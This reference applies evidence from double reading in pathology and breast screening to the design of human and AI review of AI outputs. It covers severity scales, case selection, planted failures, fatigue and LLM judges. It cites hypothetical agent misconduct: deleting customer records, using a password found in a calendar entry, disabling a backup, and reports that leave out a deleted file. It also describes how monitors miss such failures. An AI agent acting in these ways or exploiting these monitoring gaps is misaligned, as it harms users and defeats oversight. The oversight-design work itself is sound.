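One dermatopathologist working alone did as well as a general pathologist supported by two dermatopathologists, and under-diagnosed fewer cases. More opinions from general pathologists did not reduce under-diagnosis. Experience also mattered for breast biopsies. Pathologists who saw at least ten a week misclassified 21.5% of cases when working alone and 14.3% when equally experienced colleagues gave the other opinions.

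For AI review, this suggests sorting cases by subject before the first review, so that a chemist reads the chemistry transcripts and a security engineer reads the ones where an agent changed access settings. Some cases will be missorted, so a reviewer who gets one outside their field should be able to pass it on without giving a verdict.

### Agreeing on what counts as severe

These comparisons all depend on what the researchers counted as a serious error. Evans and Snead (2024) point out in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* that the 116 studies behind the College's 2015 guideline used 81 different definitions of a major or significant discrepancy. The College sorted most of these definitions into three kinds: a clinically significant change of diagnosis, an actual or possible change of treatment, and an actual or possible change in the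 patient's outcome.

The number of important errors a second review finds can change several-fold with the definition of "important". Evans and Snead describe a study of prostate biopsies from 3,251 patients in which a second review found 87 errors. Finding the missed lesions earlier would definitely have changed care in 15 cases and might have changed it in another 17, so the count of important errors could be 87, 32 or 15.

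Judging errors by their outcome also makes the rating depend on luck. In a test of an AI tool for prostate biopsies, the tool missed cancer in five tissue samples, but in four of the patients it detected cancer in another sample. Those misses probably made little difference to the patients, though the same miss could be serious in someone with only one affected sample. Reviewers of AI outputs should therefore rate the harm an output could have caused, and count a safeguard only if it is a routine part of the system. For example, an agent that deletes customer records has failed severely even if an engineer happens to have a copy on a laptop.

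A scale with few levels is easier to apply consistently. When pathologists agree poorly on grades, the College's 2026 update advises using established grading systems, often with fewer levels, and placing the boundaries where they matter for treatment. In one small study that Dintzis and colleagues list, merging the categories "suspicious" and "malignant" for 70 breast samples raised agreement from 70% to 81%. Merging categories can never lower agreement, so that result alone does not show that the merged scale is better. Two levels are worth merging if the team would handle cases in both the same way.

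A severity scale for AI outputs might look like this:

| Level | Test | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Someone could die or be badly hurt, or the damage could not be undone | Workable instructions for a poison; an agent deletes the only copy of customer records | Full investigation at once |
| Moderate | Real harm or loss that someone could put right | An agent overwrites a file that the nightly backup can restore | An arbitrator decides |
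| Minor | Annoyance or wasted time | A rude answer | Log it |

The tests refer to consequences that a reviewer can argue for using the transcript, and avoid words such as "unacceptable", which each person will read differently. The instructions should include pairs of similar examples that fall on opposite sides of each boundary, because reviewers will disagree most about cases near a boundary. They should also cover what to do when a reviewer is torn between two levels. The safer default is to choose the higher level and note the doubt.

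The team should then try out the scale by having reviewers rate the same transcripts separately. Overall agreement is a poor test here too, so the team should look only at the cases that someone called severe. If two reviewers both call a cases severe, and only one of them does so for d cases, then

agreement on severe cases = 2a ÷ (2a + d).

The formula gives only 65% for decisions to recall at the English first screens, against an overall agreement of 93.6%. If agreement is low, the reviewers can discuss the cases they rated differently, rewrite the wording that caused the disagreement and test the new version on new transcripts. Some of the transcripts should contain failures that the team already understands, since reviewers can also agree on the wrong answer.

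### Choosing cases in a queue of AI outputs

The studies above tested selection rules on biopsies and scans, so the following comparison for AI outputs is inference.

| Basis for choosing cases | Most useful for | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer's doubt | Borderline or unfamiliar cases | Failures that the first reviewer cleared with confidence |
| Risk of the task | Failures where an agent had the power to do damage | Failures in tasks that looked safe |
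| Topic | Kinds of failure that reviewers are known to miss | New kinds of failure, and failures in topics that nobody has checked |
| Random draw | Failures that nobody thought to look for | Most rare failures, unless the sample is very large |
| Severity of first verdict | False alarms | Failures that the first reviewer cleared or rated too mild |

The team can start with the risk of the task, which it can judge without relying on the first reviewer. An agent that can spend money, delete data or change security settings needs closer attention than one that can only draft text. The rating should depend on what the agent had access to as well as what the user asked for. For example, an agent asked to tidy a calendar may find a password in one of the entries and use it.

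Rules that send cases to a second reviewer by topic are based on past errors, so they go out of date when a developer releases a new model or when people who misuse it learn which subjects to disguise. When reviewers refer cases because they are in doubt, the main thing is to make asking easy, with a single button and no penalty for using it often. A reviewer who never asks may be very good or may not recognise what they are missing, and the team should find out which is true.

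Random selection needs a large sample to catch rare failures. In the example from the start of this reference, the first reviewer cleared 9,600 cases, of which 20 were true failures. A random 5% of those cases would contain one failure on average and would have a 36% chance of containing none. Random review is more useful for estimating how many failures the other rules miss.

A team will usually do best by combining targeted and random selection. Suppose it has time for 1,000 second readings of those 9,600 cleared cases. A random sample of that size would include about two of the 20 failures. Now suppose that 500 of the cases are high-risk tasks, with ten of the failures among them, and that reviewers had doubts about another 300, which include three more. The team could read both groups again and still have 200 readings left for a random sample. The second reviewer would then see about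 13 of the failures. These numbers are invented, and real risk ratings might predict failures less well. If the ratings had no predictive value, the team would on average do no worse than with a random sample.

All these cases should go into one queue that doesn't show the second reviewer why each was chosen. A label such as "first reviewer unsure" would undo the blinding. The software should still record the reason, so that the team can later count the failures found under each rule and move second readings to the rules with the most.

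## Keeping reviewers alert when severe failures are rare

Almost everything reviewers read will be harmless, however a team chooses cases for review. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 AI outputs in a queue are severe failures, and one reviewer catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless outputs. That reviewer raises 14 correct flags and 4,999 false ones, so only one flag in 358 is correct.

Flags are much more likely to be correct in mammography. In the English data that Cooper and colleagues analysed, centres found cancer in about 9 women per 1,000, and each reader recalled about 5% of women. At that prevalence, 100,000 cases would contain 900 true failures, and the same reviewer would raise 5,585 flags, of which 630, or about one in nine, would be correct. To match that ratio in the AI queue and still catch 14 failures, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about 0.11% of the harmless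 outputs.

Reviewers also get little practice when severe failures are rare. A reader in England who examines the mammograms of 5,000 women a year, the required minimum, sees about 45 women with cancer. Someone who reads 50 transcripts a day from the AI queue would see a severe failure about twice a year.

### People miss more when there is less to find

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked untrained volunteers to find tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the researchers' article in Scientific American, describes another experiment,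 in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags held one, and about 40% of the same weapons when 2% did.

The best evidence that this happens to experts comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case, and the additions raised cancer prevalence only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

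The clinic and the test session differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, and people may concentrate harder when someone is scoring them. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They could not test both prevalences in the same setting, because radiologists would notice if half their clinic patients had cancer, and nobody would read thousands of normal mammograms for a laboratory test. The 30% is also not the hospital's usual miss rate, because the researchers included some cancers that radiologists had already missed once.

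People may miss extremely rare types of target even more often. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players inspect luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those in less than 0.15%. Phone players have little at stake, so the gap may be a different size for professionals. The finding still matters for AI review, because each kind of severe failure may be very rare even if severe failures as a group are fairly common.

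Some studies of radiologists found much smaller effects. A laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues, which Evans and colleagues discuss, found that prevalence did not change how well radiologists separated abnormal images from normal ones, though a later analysis found that their confidence ratings had shifted. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two studies in which 22 radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, after hearing that 9, 15 or 22 were abnormal. They spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they expected the fewest abnormalities and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected the most. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues report in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* that accuracy did not differ in earlier eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays. However, the 22 radiologists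 were never led to expect a prevalence below 30%, which is far from rare.

### A stricter threshold or weaker detection

A reviewer can miss more failures for two different reasons, and signal detection theory is a way to separate them. The theory assumes that each case arouses some degree of suspicion and that the reviewer flags it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Severe failures arouse more suspicion on average, but some harmless cases look worse than some failures. Misses rise if the reviewer adopts a stricter threshold, or if the reviewer becomes less able to tell failures from harmless cases. Psychologists measure that ability with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

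d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-flag rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains, psychologists often call d′ itself "sensitivity", which differs from the medical meaning.

The reviewer in the opening example has a d′ of about 2.2. The table shows the results for the same queue if d′ stays constant and only the threshold changes.

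| Threshold | Harmless outputs flagged | Severe failures caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 20% | 18 of 20 | 1 in 1,100 |
| As in the example | 5% | 14 of 20 | 1 in 358 |
| Stricter | 1% | 9 of 20 | 1 in 115 |

A manager who mostly sees false alarms would think the strictest reviewer had improved, even though that reviewer lets five more severe failures through.

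The formula gives a d′ of about 1.8 for the Boston test session and 1.4 for the clinic. The radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the session and 20% in the clinic. If only their threshold had changed, misses would have risen from 12% to about 17%, but they rose to 30%. The remaining increase could mean that the radiologists searched less well in the clinic. But the clinic's false-flag rate is based on only 50 healthy cases, and the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 11%, in which case a stricter threshold would explain nearly all of the increase in misses.

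A much larger body of data suggests that rarity mainly changes the threshold. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rarer, people's thresholds were stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, while the change in d′ was small enough to be due to chance. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with usable data. Most of the rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images, so the analysis is weak evidence about a queue where 0.02% of outputs are severe failures.

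People also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, so a stricter threshold does not account for every miss. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects in each image as targets became rarer. The equivalent in a long transcript would be skimming the middle of an agent's session, where a reviewer could skip a dangerous command and so fail to flag it, whatever their threshold.

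Feedback changes how people respond to rarity. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards strictness when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that another image was harmless, which probably leads people to expect the same of the next one. Without feedback, the shift was smaller. In some sorting tasks it reversed, and as one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would previously have left out.

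Reviewers of AI outputs both search for dangerous steps and decide whether those steps count as severe. Because they rarely learn whether they were right, some may grow too strict about what counts as severe, and others may start to call milder outputs severe. A change in the flag rate could come from this drift or from a change in the model. To tell the difference, the team can give reviewers a comparable set of borderline transcripts every few months and see whether their verdicts change.

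### Fatigue and the order of cases

Reviewers may also get worse as a session goes on. This concern dates from the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. In double reading, fatigue could cause both readers to miss the same cases if they start at the same end of a batch, because they will both be tired when they reach the later ones.

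The CO-OPS trial, which supplied the data for Cooper and colleagues and Quinn and colleagues, tested whether it helps to have two readers view the same batch of mammograms in opposite orders, so that each is fresh for different women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports the trial. Software at 46 English centres randomly assigned 37,688 batches, from 1,194,147 women. The second reader worked in the opposite order to the first for half the batches and in the same order for the rest.

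| | Opposite order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the results rule out a gain that large. The median batch covered only 35 women, so readers may not have had time to tire.

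However, many readers worked through several batches in a row, so Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) could study longer sessions in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. They followed first readers through up to 200 mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which is over two hours of work for most. Recall rates fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The share of cancers detected did not fall significantly. The pattern appeared whichever end of the batch a reader started from, so difficult cases coming first did not cause it.

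The non-significant result still leaves room for some harm. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five additional mammograms, which compounds to a drop of about 8% over 200 mammograms (confidence interval: a drop of about 21% to a rise of 3%). A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, described in the same paper, found a small loss. Over the first 100 cases in a session, per 1,000 women, radiologists detected 0.2 fewer cancers (a 5% drop) and raised 10 fewer false alarms. In both countries, readers seem to become more reluctant to flag cases as a session goes on, much as people do when targets are rare.

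These results do not support strict limits on session length for people who set their own pace. In an airport study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite, screeners who could work for up to an hour and stop when they liked detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. Detection declined over time only when bags arrived quickly. English rules for cervical screening nonetheless call for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European airport rules call for one every 20 to 30 minutes.

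By inference, someone reading stored transcripts can probably choose when to rest, and the team should avoid interrupting them. Someone who approves an agent's actions as they happen is more like the radar operator, because requests arrive at the agent's pace and a delay holds up the work. The team should limit how many requests each of these reviewers gets per hour, and let the agent wait when a reviewer needs a break.

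### Practice bursts and planted failures

The most successful laboratory remedy for the prevalence effect is to give people short bursts of images in which targets are common. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in a 2007 study, and only these bursts improved detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that volunteers searched 1,000 luggage images, 2% of which held a target, without feedback. Ten blocks of 40 images interrupted this task, with a target in half the images and feedback on each answer. The volunteers then missed targets no more often in the rare-target images than in the blocks, but they raised more false alarms, so their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) stayed about the same.

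Bursts may do more for trained people. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which new airport screeners examined five sets of bags, with many weapons only in the fourth. Their detection improved in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Chen and Howe report that d′ rose in this study and in one of cytologists, who examine cell samples for cervical cancer. They also note that the benefit fades within a few dozen images, so a team relying on bursts would have to repeat them throughout the day. Researchers have yet to show that bursts reduce missed cancers in a working clinic.

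Planting known targets throughout the queue avoids the fading. Chen and Howe tested whether it could replace double reading. One person checked each image instead of two, and used the time saved to check extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and participants received feedback on the planted ones. In the more realistic of two experiments, which used fuzzy discs in place of tumours, these single readers probably found more of the real targets than pairs did, but their false alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20%. Their d′ was no better, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The participants were mostly students, with only seven pairs in the double-reading condition, so the experiment is weak evidence about experts.

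An AI queue would also need many planted failures before failures seemed noticeably more common to its reviewers. In the queue of 100,000 outputs with 20 severe failures, about 990 planted ones would raise the apparent prevalence to 1%, the level at which the Boston radiologists still missed 30% of cancers. Reaching 10% would take about 11,100, and reaching 50% would take nearly as many planted failures as there are real outputs. Planting a few each week can show whether reviewers are paying attention and give them practice, but it is unlikely to remove the prevalence effect.

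Filtering also raises prevalence, and it gives reviewers fewer outputs to read. If an automatic filter passed on 2,000 of the 100,000 outputs, including 18 of the 20 severe failures, prevalence would be 0.9%, as in breast screening. The same reviewer would raise about 99 false flags instead of 4,999 and catch 12 or 13 failures instead of 14. The reviewer might also become more alert, but that is untested. Evans and colleagues proposed a comparable experiment. Researchers would plant cases among women already recalled for assessment, a group in which cancer is much more common.

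Kunar and colleagues describe several other remedies, mostly tested on people with no medical training:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Make people respond more slowly | Little or no effect |
| Show each image in two parts | Little effect |
| Pay more for finding rare targets | Fewer misses |
| Have people sign a pledge to do their best | Fewer misses in a search for letters, but not in mammograms |
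| Stress the medical importance of the task | Fewer misses in mammograms |
| Tell people, falsely, that they miss twice as many cancers as others do | Fewer misses, but more false alarms |
| Give false feedback about both misses and false alarms | No fewer misses, and more false alarms |

Explaining why the work matters takes little effort, so teams may as well do it. False feedback is a poor choice outside a laboratory, because reviewers who discovered the deception would have reason to distrust genuine feedback. Teams can instead openly loosen the threshold for flagging, by telling reviewers that most flags are expected to be wrong and how many false flags the next stage can handle. It is uncertain whether such an instruction works. Wolfe, writing in Scientific American, doubts that people can overcome the effect just by telling themselves that the task is important.

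### Making planted cases realistic

English readers also take a yearly test called PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), in which they read a prepared set of mammograms. A test like this can show that a reader does not recognise a certain kind of tumour. It is less useful for measuring alertness, because readers know they are being tested. The Boston radiologists missed far more cancers at work than under test conditions, so a good score on a test set of AI transcripts would not prove that a reviewer catches severe failures during routine review.

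Airports test screeners during normal work with threat image projection, software that inserts images of simulated weapons into X-rays of real bags. This testing does not guarantee good detection. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which airport screeners missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives. The inserted images may be easier to spot than deliberately hidden objects.

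Planted cases give false reassurance when reviewers can recognise them, because reviewers would then catch the planted failures without getting any better at catching real ones. Evans and colleagues gave each planted mammogram an invented name, date of birth and record number. Reviewers could recognise a planted transcript by an old model version, an unusually short session or the writing style of the colleague who made it up. The safest source is a real failure from the same kind of task, with the identifying details changed. The team should plant harmless transcripts in the same way, as Evans and colleagues did, so that an odd-looking record is not a sign of danger. It can also occasionally ask reviewers to guess which cases were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the planted cases need to be more realistic.

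Planted failures also have to match the ones the team is worried about. In one of Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, which Chen and Howe describe, people looking for "any tool" found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a gun in 1%. Planting rude answers would probably not help reviewers notice an agent that disables a backup. Even a varied set can contain only the kinds of failure the team already knows about, and it may draw attention away from new ones.

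Reviewers should learn the result of a planted case as soon as they save a verdict, while they still remember what they looked at. The software also has to stop a flag on a planted case from having real consequences. In Boston, the software revealed that a case was planted only if a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. That protected the clinic, but a radiologist who missed a planted cancer was not informed. An AI team should also tell reviewers about their misses and show them the passage they overlooked.

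## Placing an AI reader in the pipeline

Software does not get tired or lose practice when failures are rare, so it is an obvious candidate to do some of the reading. Breast screening programmes have tested AI systems that score each mammogram for signs of cancer, and AI developers use language models to grade the outputs of other models. The benefit depends on where in the pipeline the AI reader is placed, because that determines which of its mistakes a person can still correct.

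| Where the AI reader works | What it can catch | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Before people, deciding how many of them read a case | Cases that deserve a closer look | Failures it scores as low risk, which get one reader or none |
| In place of the second reader | Failures the first reader missed | Failures that only a second person would have noticed |
| Beside a reader, as an aid | Failures the reader overlooked | Failures the reader would have flagged without a wrong suggestion |
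| After people, checking cleared cases | Shared misses | No failure that people flagged, but a low score can make the remaining cases look safer than they are |

### Before people

The best evidence on sorting cases comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. It assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The software also helped radiologists detect cancers, so the trial cannot separate the effect of sorting from the effect of this help.

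The detection rates below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports that the AI group needed 44% less reading.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

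The MASAI trial was designed mainly to rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. It narrowly succeeded, with a confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The result shows that one reader is enough for most mammograms when software picks out those that need a second, but it doesn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit of AI support. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that the next screen would have found or that would never have caused harm. Finding them still raises sensitivity, which would have been about 78% even if interval cancers had not fallen at all. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in situ ones, and the AI group had fewer interval cancers larger than 2 cm (38 against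 48).

A cancer that the software scores low can be easier to miss, because only one person then looks for it. In Norwegian records, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version gave it to 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers and 44.5% of the interval cancers. The upgrade improved recognition of cancers that people already find, but not of those they miss. A team that tests a new filter only on failures its reviewers have caught could easily conclude, wrongly, that the filter has become better at recognising the failures they miss.

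Some researchers would go further and leave low-scoring cases unread. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian simulation on 30,724 examinations that cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Going from two readers to one cuts reading by at most half, so a 70% cut means that some examinations are not read by anyone. The 2.7% also excludes interval cancers, which a person might have caught but could not if the examination went unread.

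### In place of the second reader

In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system all read the same mammograms, so the researchers could compare pairings on the same women. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to combine AI with double reading, gives the total as 55,581 examinations. One radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval from no change to 9% more). The AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists (confidence interval from 7% fewer to 4% more).

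Studies in England show that the effect of adding an AI reader depends heavily on arbitration. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography tool on 115,973 past examinations. The tool flagged 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, with similar specificity. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the tool raised cancer detection by 17.7%.

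That gain almost disappeared when people did the arbitrating. Warren and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, used the same tool in the London arbitration study described earlier, which covered 45,602 women at two centres. With the AI as second reader, the programme would have found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.6 with two human readers, a difference that chance could explain. Sensitivity was 49.2% against 48.0%, and specificity 96.8% against 96.5%. (The sensitivities count cancers found up to 39 months later.)

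The tool did flag many cancers early, but arbitrators dismissed most of those flags. In 371 of the women, doctors found the cancer only after the original screen:

| Readers | Flagged before arbitration | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 51 | 21 |
| One person and the AI | 124 | 31 |

One reason may be that the tool analysed only the current mammogram, while arbitrators often had earlier ones too. Three quarters of the correct AI flags they dismissed came from women with earlier images, and an area looks harmless if it has not changed for three years. Arbitrators also saw boxes around suspicious areas but no explanation of what the tool had detected. Simulations that assume arbitrators will treat an AI flag like a colleague's are therefore likely to overstate the benefit.

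### The extra load on arbitration

An AI reader and a person disagree more often than two people do. At the London centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the share of women going to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. At the other centre, which arbitrates every flag, it rose from 11.3% to 13.8%. Of the 8,732 arbitrations in the study, 8,148 were false alarms, concerning women without cancer.

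Even so, the AI saved time overall. Warren and colleagues estimate that it cut reading time by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other. However, recalculating from their counts, and their assumption that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, gives a saving of about a third at both. The AI could not read 8.7% of examinations, such as those of women with implants, and these would still need two human readers.

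In general, replacing the second reviewer saves one reading per case and adds some arbitrations, so it saves human time only if

extra share of cases arbitrated × length of an arbitration (in readings) < 1.

At the first London centre, the left side is 0.055 × 5, or about 0.28. The result could differ for AI outputs. If a reviewer takes three minutes to read an output and specialists take an hour to settle a disagreement, the same rise of 5.5 percentage points would take slightly more time than it saved.

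A programme can reduce the workload by accepting the AI's verdict when it matches the first reader's and asking a second person when it doesn't. A Danish team simulated this on 249,402 mammograms and reported the results at *AI in breast cancer screening*, a European Society of Radiology (ESR) conference session. The arbitration rate fell by 1.5 percentage points, but sensitivity fell by 4.5 points because no second person looked at the cancers that the AI and the first reader had both cleared.

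The number of disagreements also depends on the score at which the AI flags a case, and a threshold that works in one place may fail in another. When researchers ran Google's tool alongside normal screening at 12 English sites, without letting it affect care, the scores shifted and they had to reset the threshold. A team that monitors AI outputs should expect scores to shift whenever a developer releases a new model, and should check the flag rate before relying on the old threshold.

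A much larger English trial, EDITH, began recruiting in November 2026 and has no results yet. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The trial covers 30 sites, according to The Citizen's report of the same title (2026).

### Beside a reader

Software that helps a single reader is older than modern AI. Computer-aided detection, developed in the 1990s, marked suspicious areas of a mammogram and left the decision to a radiologist. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, reviewed the evidence and found one study of reasonable quality, the British trial CADET II. It compared one reader using the software with two readers on the same 28,204 women. The two methods found almost the same number of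 cancers (7.02 and 7.06 per 1,000), but the single reader with software recalled more women (3.9% against 3.4%).

The two methods found similar numbers of cancers, but only 170 of the 227 were found by both, so each method found nearly 30 that the other missed. Azavedo and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to say that one reader with software was as good as two. The software of that period also made about 400 false marks for every correct one, which gave readers good reason to ignore it.

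*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a German study of AI in routine screening that covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The software labelled over half of all mammograms "normal" before anyone read them. If a radiologist cleared one of the mammograms it rated most suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the verdict or keep it. Screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were similar.

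PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and they used it more often on those it had labelled normal. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the statistical adjustment for that choice. Most of the additional cancers were in situ. Detection of the most aggressive (grade 3) invasive cancers was lower with AI, at 0.6 per 1,000 against 0.8, although the difference was only just statistically significant. A team that cares mainly about severe failures should therefore be cautious about the headline figure.

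Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers in the AI group. They rejected the other 1,156, and we cannot tell from the figures for cancers found at screening how many of those alerts were correct.

### When readers follow the AI too much or too little

An AI aid can also lead a reader to abandon a correct verdict. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with suggested scores that they believed came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions made readers of all experience levels less accurate, and roughly halved the accuracy even of experienced radiologists, as Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) note in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. This tendency to accept a machine's answer is called automation bias. Readers may take less care in an experiment than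 they would with patients, so the effect in a clinic could be smaller.

PRAIM offers a rough check on whether reassuring labels have a similar effect in practice, because the software labelled every mammogram but showed the labels only to radiologists who used it. Among mammograms labelled normal, radiologists found cancer in 20 of 154,891 in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 of 107,164 in the other group (2.3 per 10,000). They also read mammograms with the label in about half the usual time. This pattern would be expected if the label made them less careful, but they sent about 5% of these cases to a consensus conference in both groups, and the cancers are so few that the difference could easily come from which examinations they chose to read with AI.

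The newer studies show as much distrust of AI as trust. German radiologists rejected about half of the alerts they saw, and the London arbitrators dismissed 93 correct AI flags. Of the 21 arbitrators who answered a survey afterwards, 15 said they only "somewhat trusted" the tool. Whether people trust the AI too much or too little probably depends on what they know of its record and what it shows them.

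It also matters when the reader sees the AI's output. A safety net can only add flags, because it appears after the reader has cleared a case. But a label shown before the reading may make the reader look less closely and miss a cancer they might have found. This is another reason to hide a model's opinion until reviewers have saved their own verdict. After that, the software should interrupt them only when the model suspects a failure they have cleared.

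### After people

An AI reader that checks cleared cases is the only one of the four that can catch shared misses without removing a human reading. ScreenTrustCAD tested this too. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, the two radiologists did not see the AI's score, and any examination above a set score went to the consensus conference even if both had cleared it. The researchers found this triple reading superior to ordinary double reading. In Aberdeen, a similar check on over 10,000 women had found at least six cancers beyond the 47 that double reading found, according to an interim report to the ESR session.

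The possible gain is smaller than it looks from AI scores alone. In a Norwegian study from the same session, software had given its top score to 120 of 289 interval cancers (42%), which suggests that it could have caught them. In 93 of the 120, it had marked the right place. But when four radiologists reviewed the images together, they thought only 25 showed enough to justify a recall, or 9% of the interval cancers. Even that may be too high, because the radiologists knew that every woman had developed cancer.

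Another look at the same image often cannot confirm an AI finding, but a different test may. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI used AI to score mammograms that radiologists had cleared. It invited women with the top 6.9% of scores to take part, and randomly assigned those who agreed to either an MRI scan or no further examination (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* gives the design). Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports the main results, published on 30 November 2026. Over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI had an interval cancer or a cancer that was already large or had spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI. The difference is large, but the rates are based on only about 20 cancers among 1,315 women.

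In both London and Sweden, software flagged images that people considered clear. The London arbitrators looked at the mammograms again and mostly dismissed the suspicion, while the Swedish researchers gathered new evidence. Similarly, if a model flags an agent's transcript that a reviewer has cleared, asking a colleague to read the same transcript may achieve little. Checking the system logs or running the agent's code would give the team new evidence.

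### Language models as judges

Developers produce far more AI outputs than people can read, so the first reader is often another language model. A model that grades outputs against written criteria is called a judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues review the use of judges in medicine, where clinicians can check the grades. The field is young, and 19 of the review's 66 references are preprints.

Judges, like mammogram readers, can agree well with experts on average and still miss the failures that matter. In one evaluation of a system that advises on the care of children, judges' safety ratings on a graded scale agreed with physicians' ratings. But when asked for a pass or fail, the judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. A judge that misses all five unsafe notes in a batch of 100 and wrongly flags five others still agrees with the clinicians on 90 of them.

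Across eight designs, AI judges reliably noticed facts that had been added or altered in a clinical note, but did little better than chance at noticing that a fact had been removed. If a note leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care when chest pain returns, nothing in the text looks wrong. Telling the judges to check for completeness barely helped. Having them compare each fact in the conversation with the note improved detection, but only partly. An agent's report that fails to mention a deleted file presents the same problem, so a judge should check the record of actions as well as the report.

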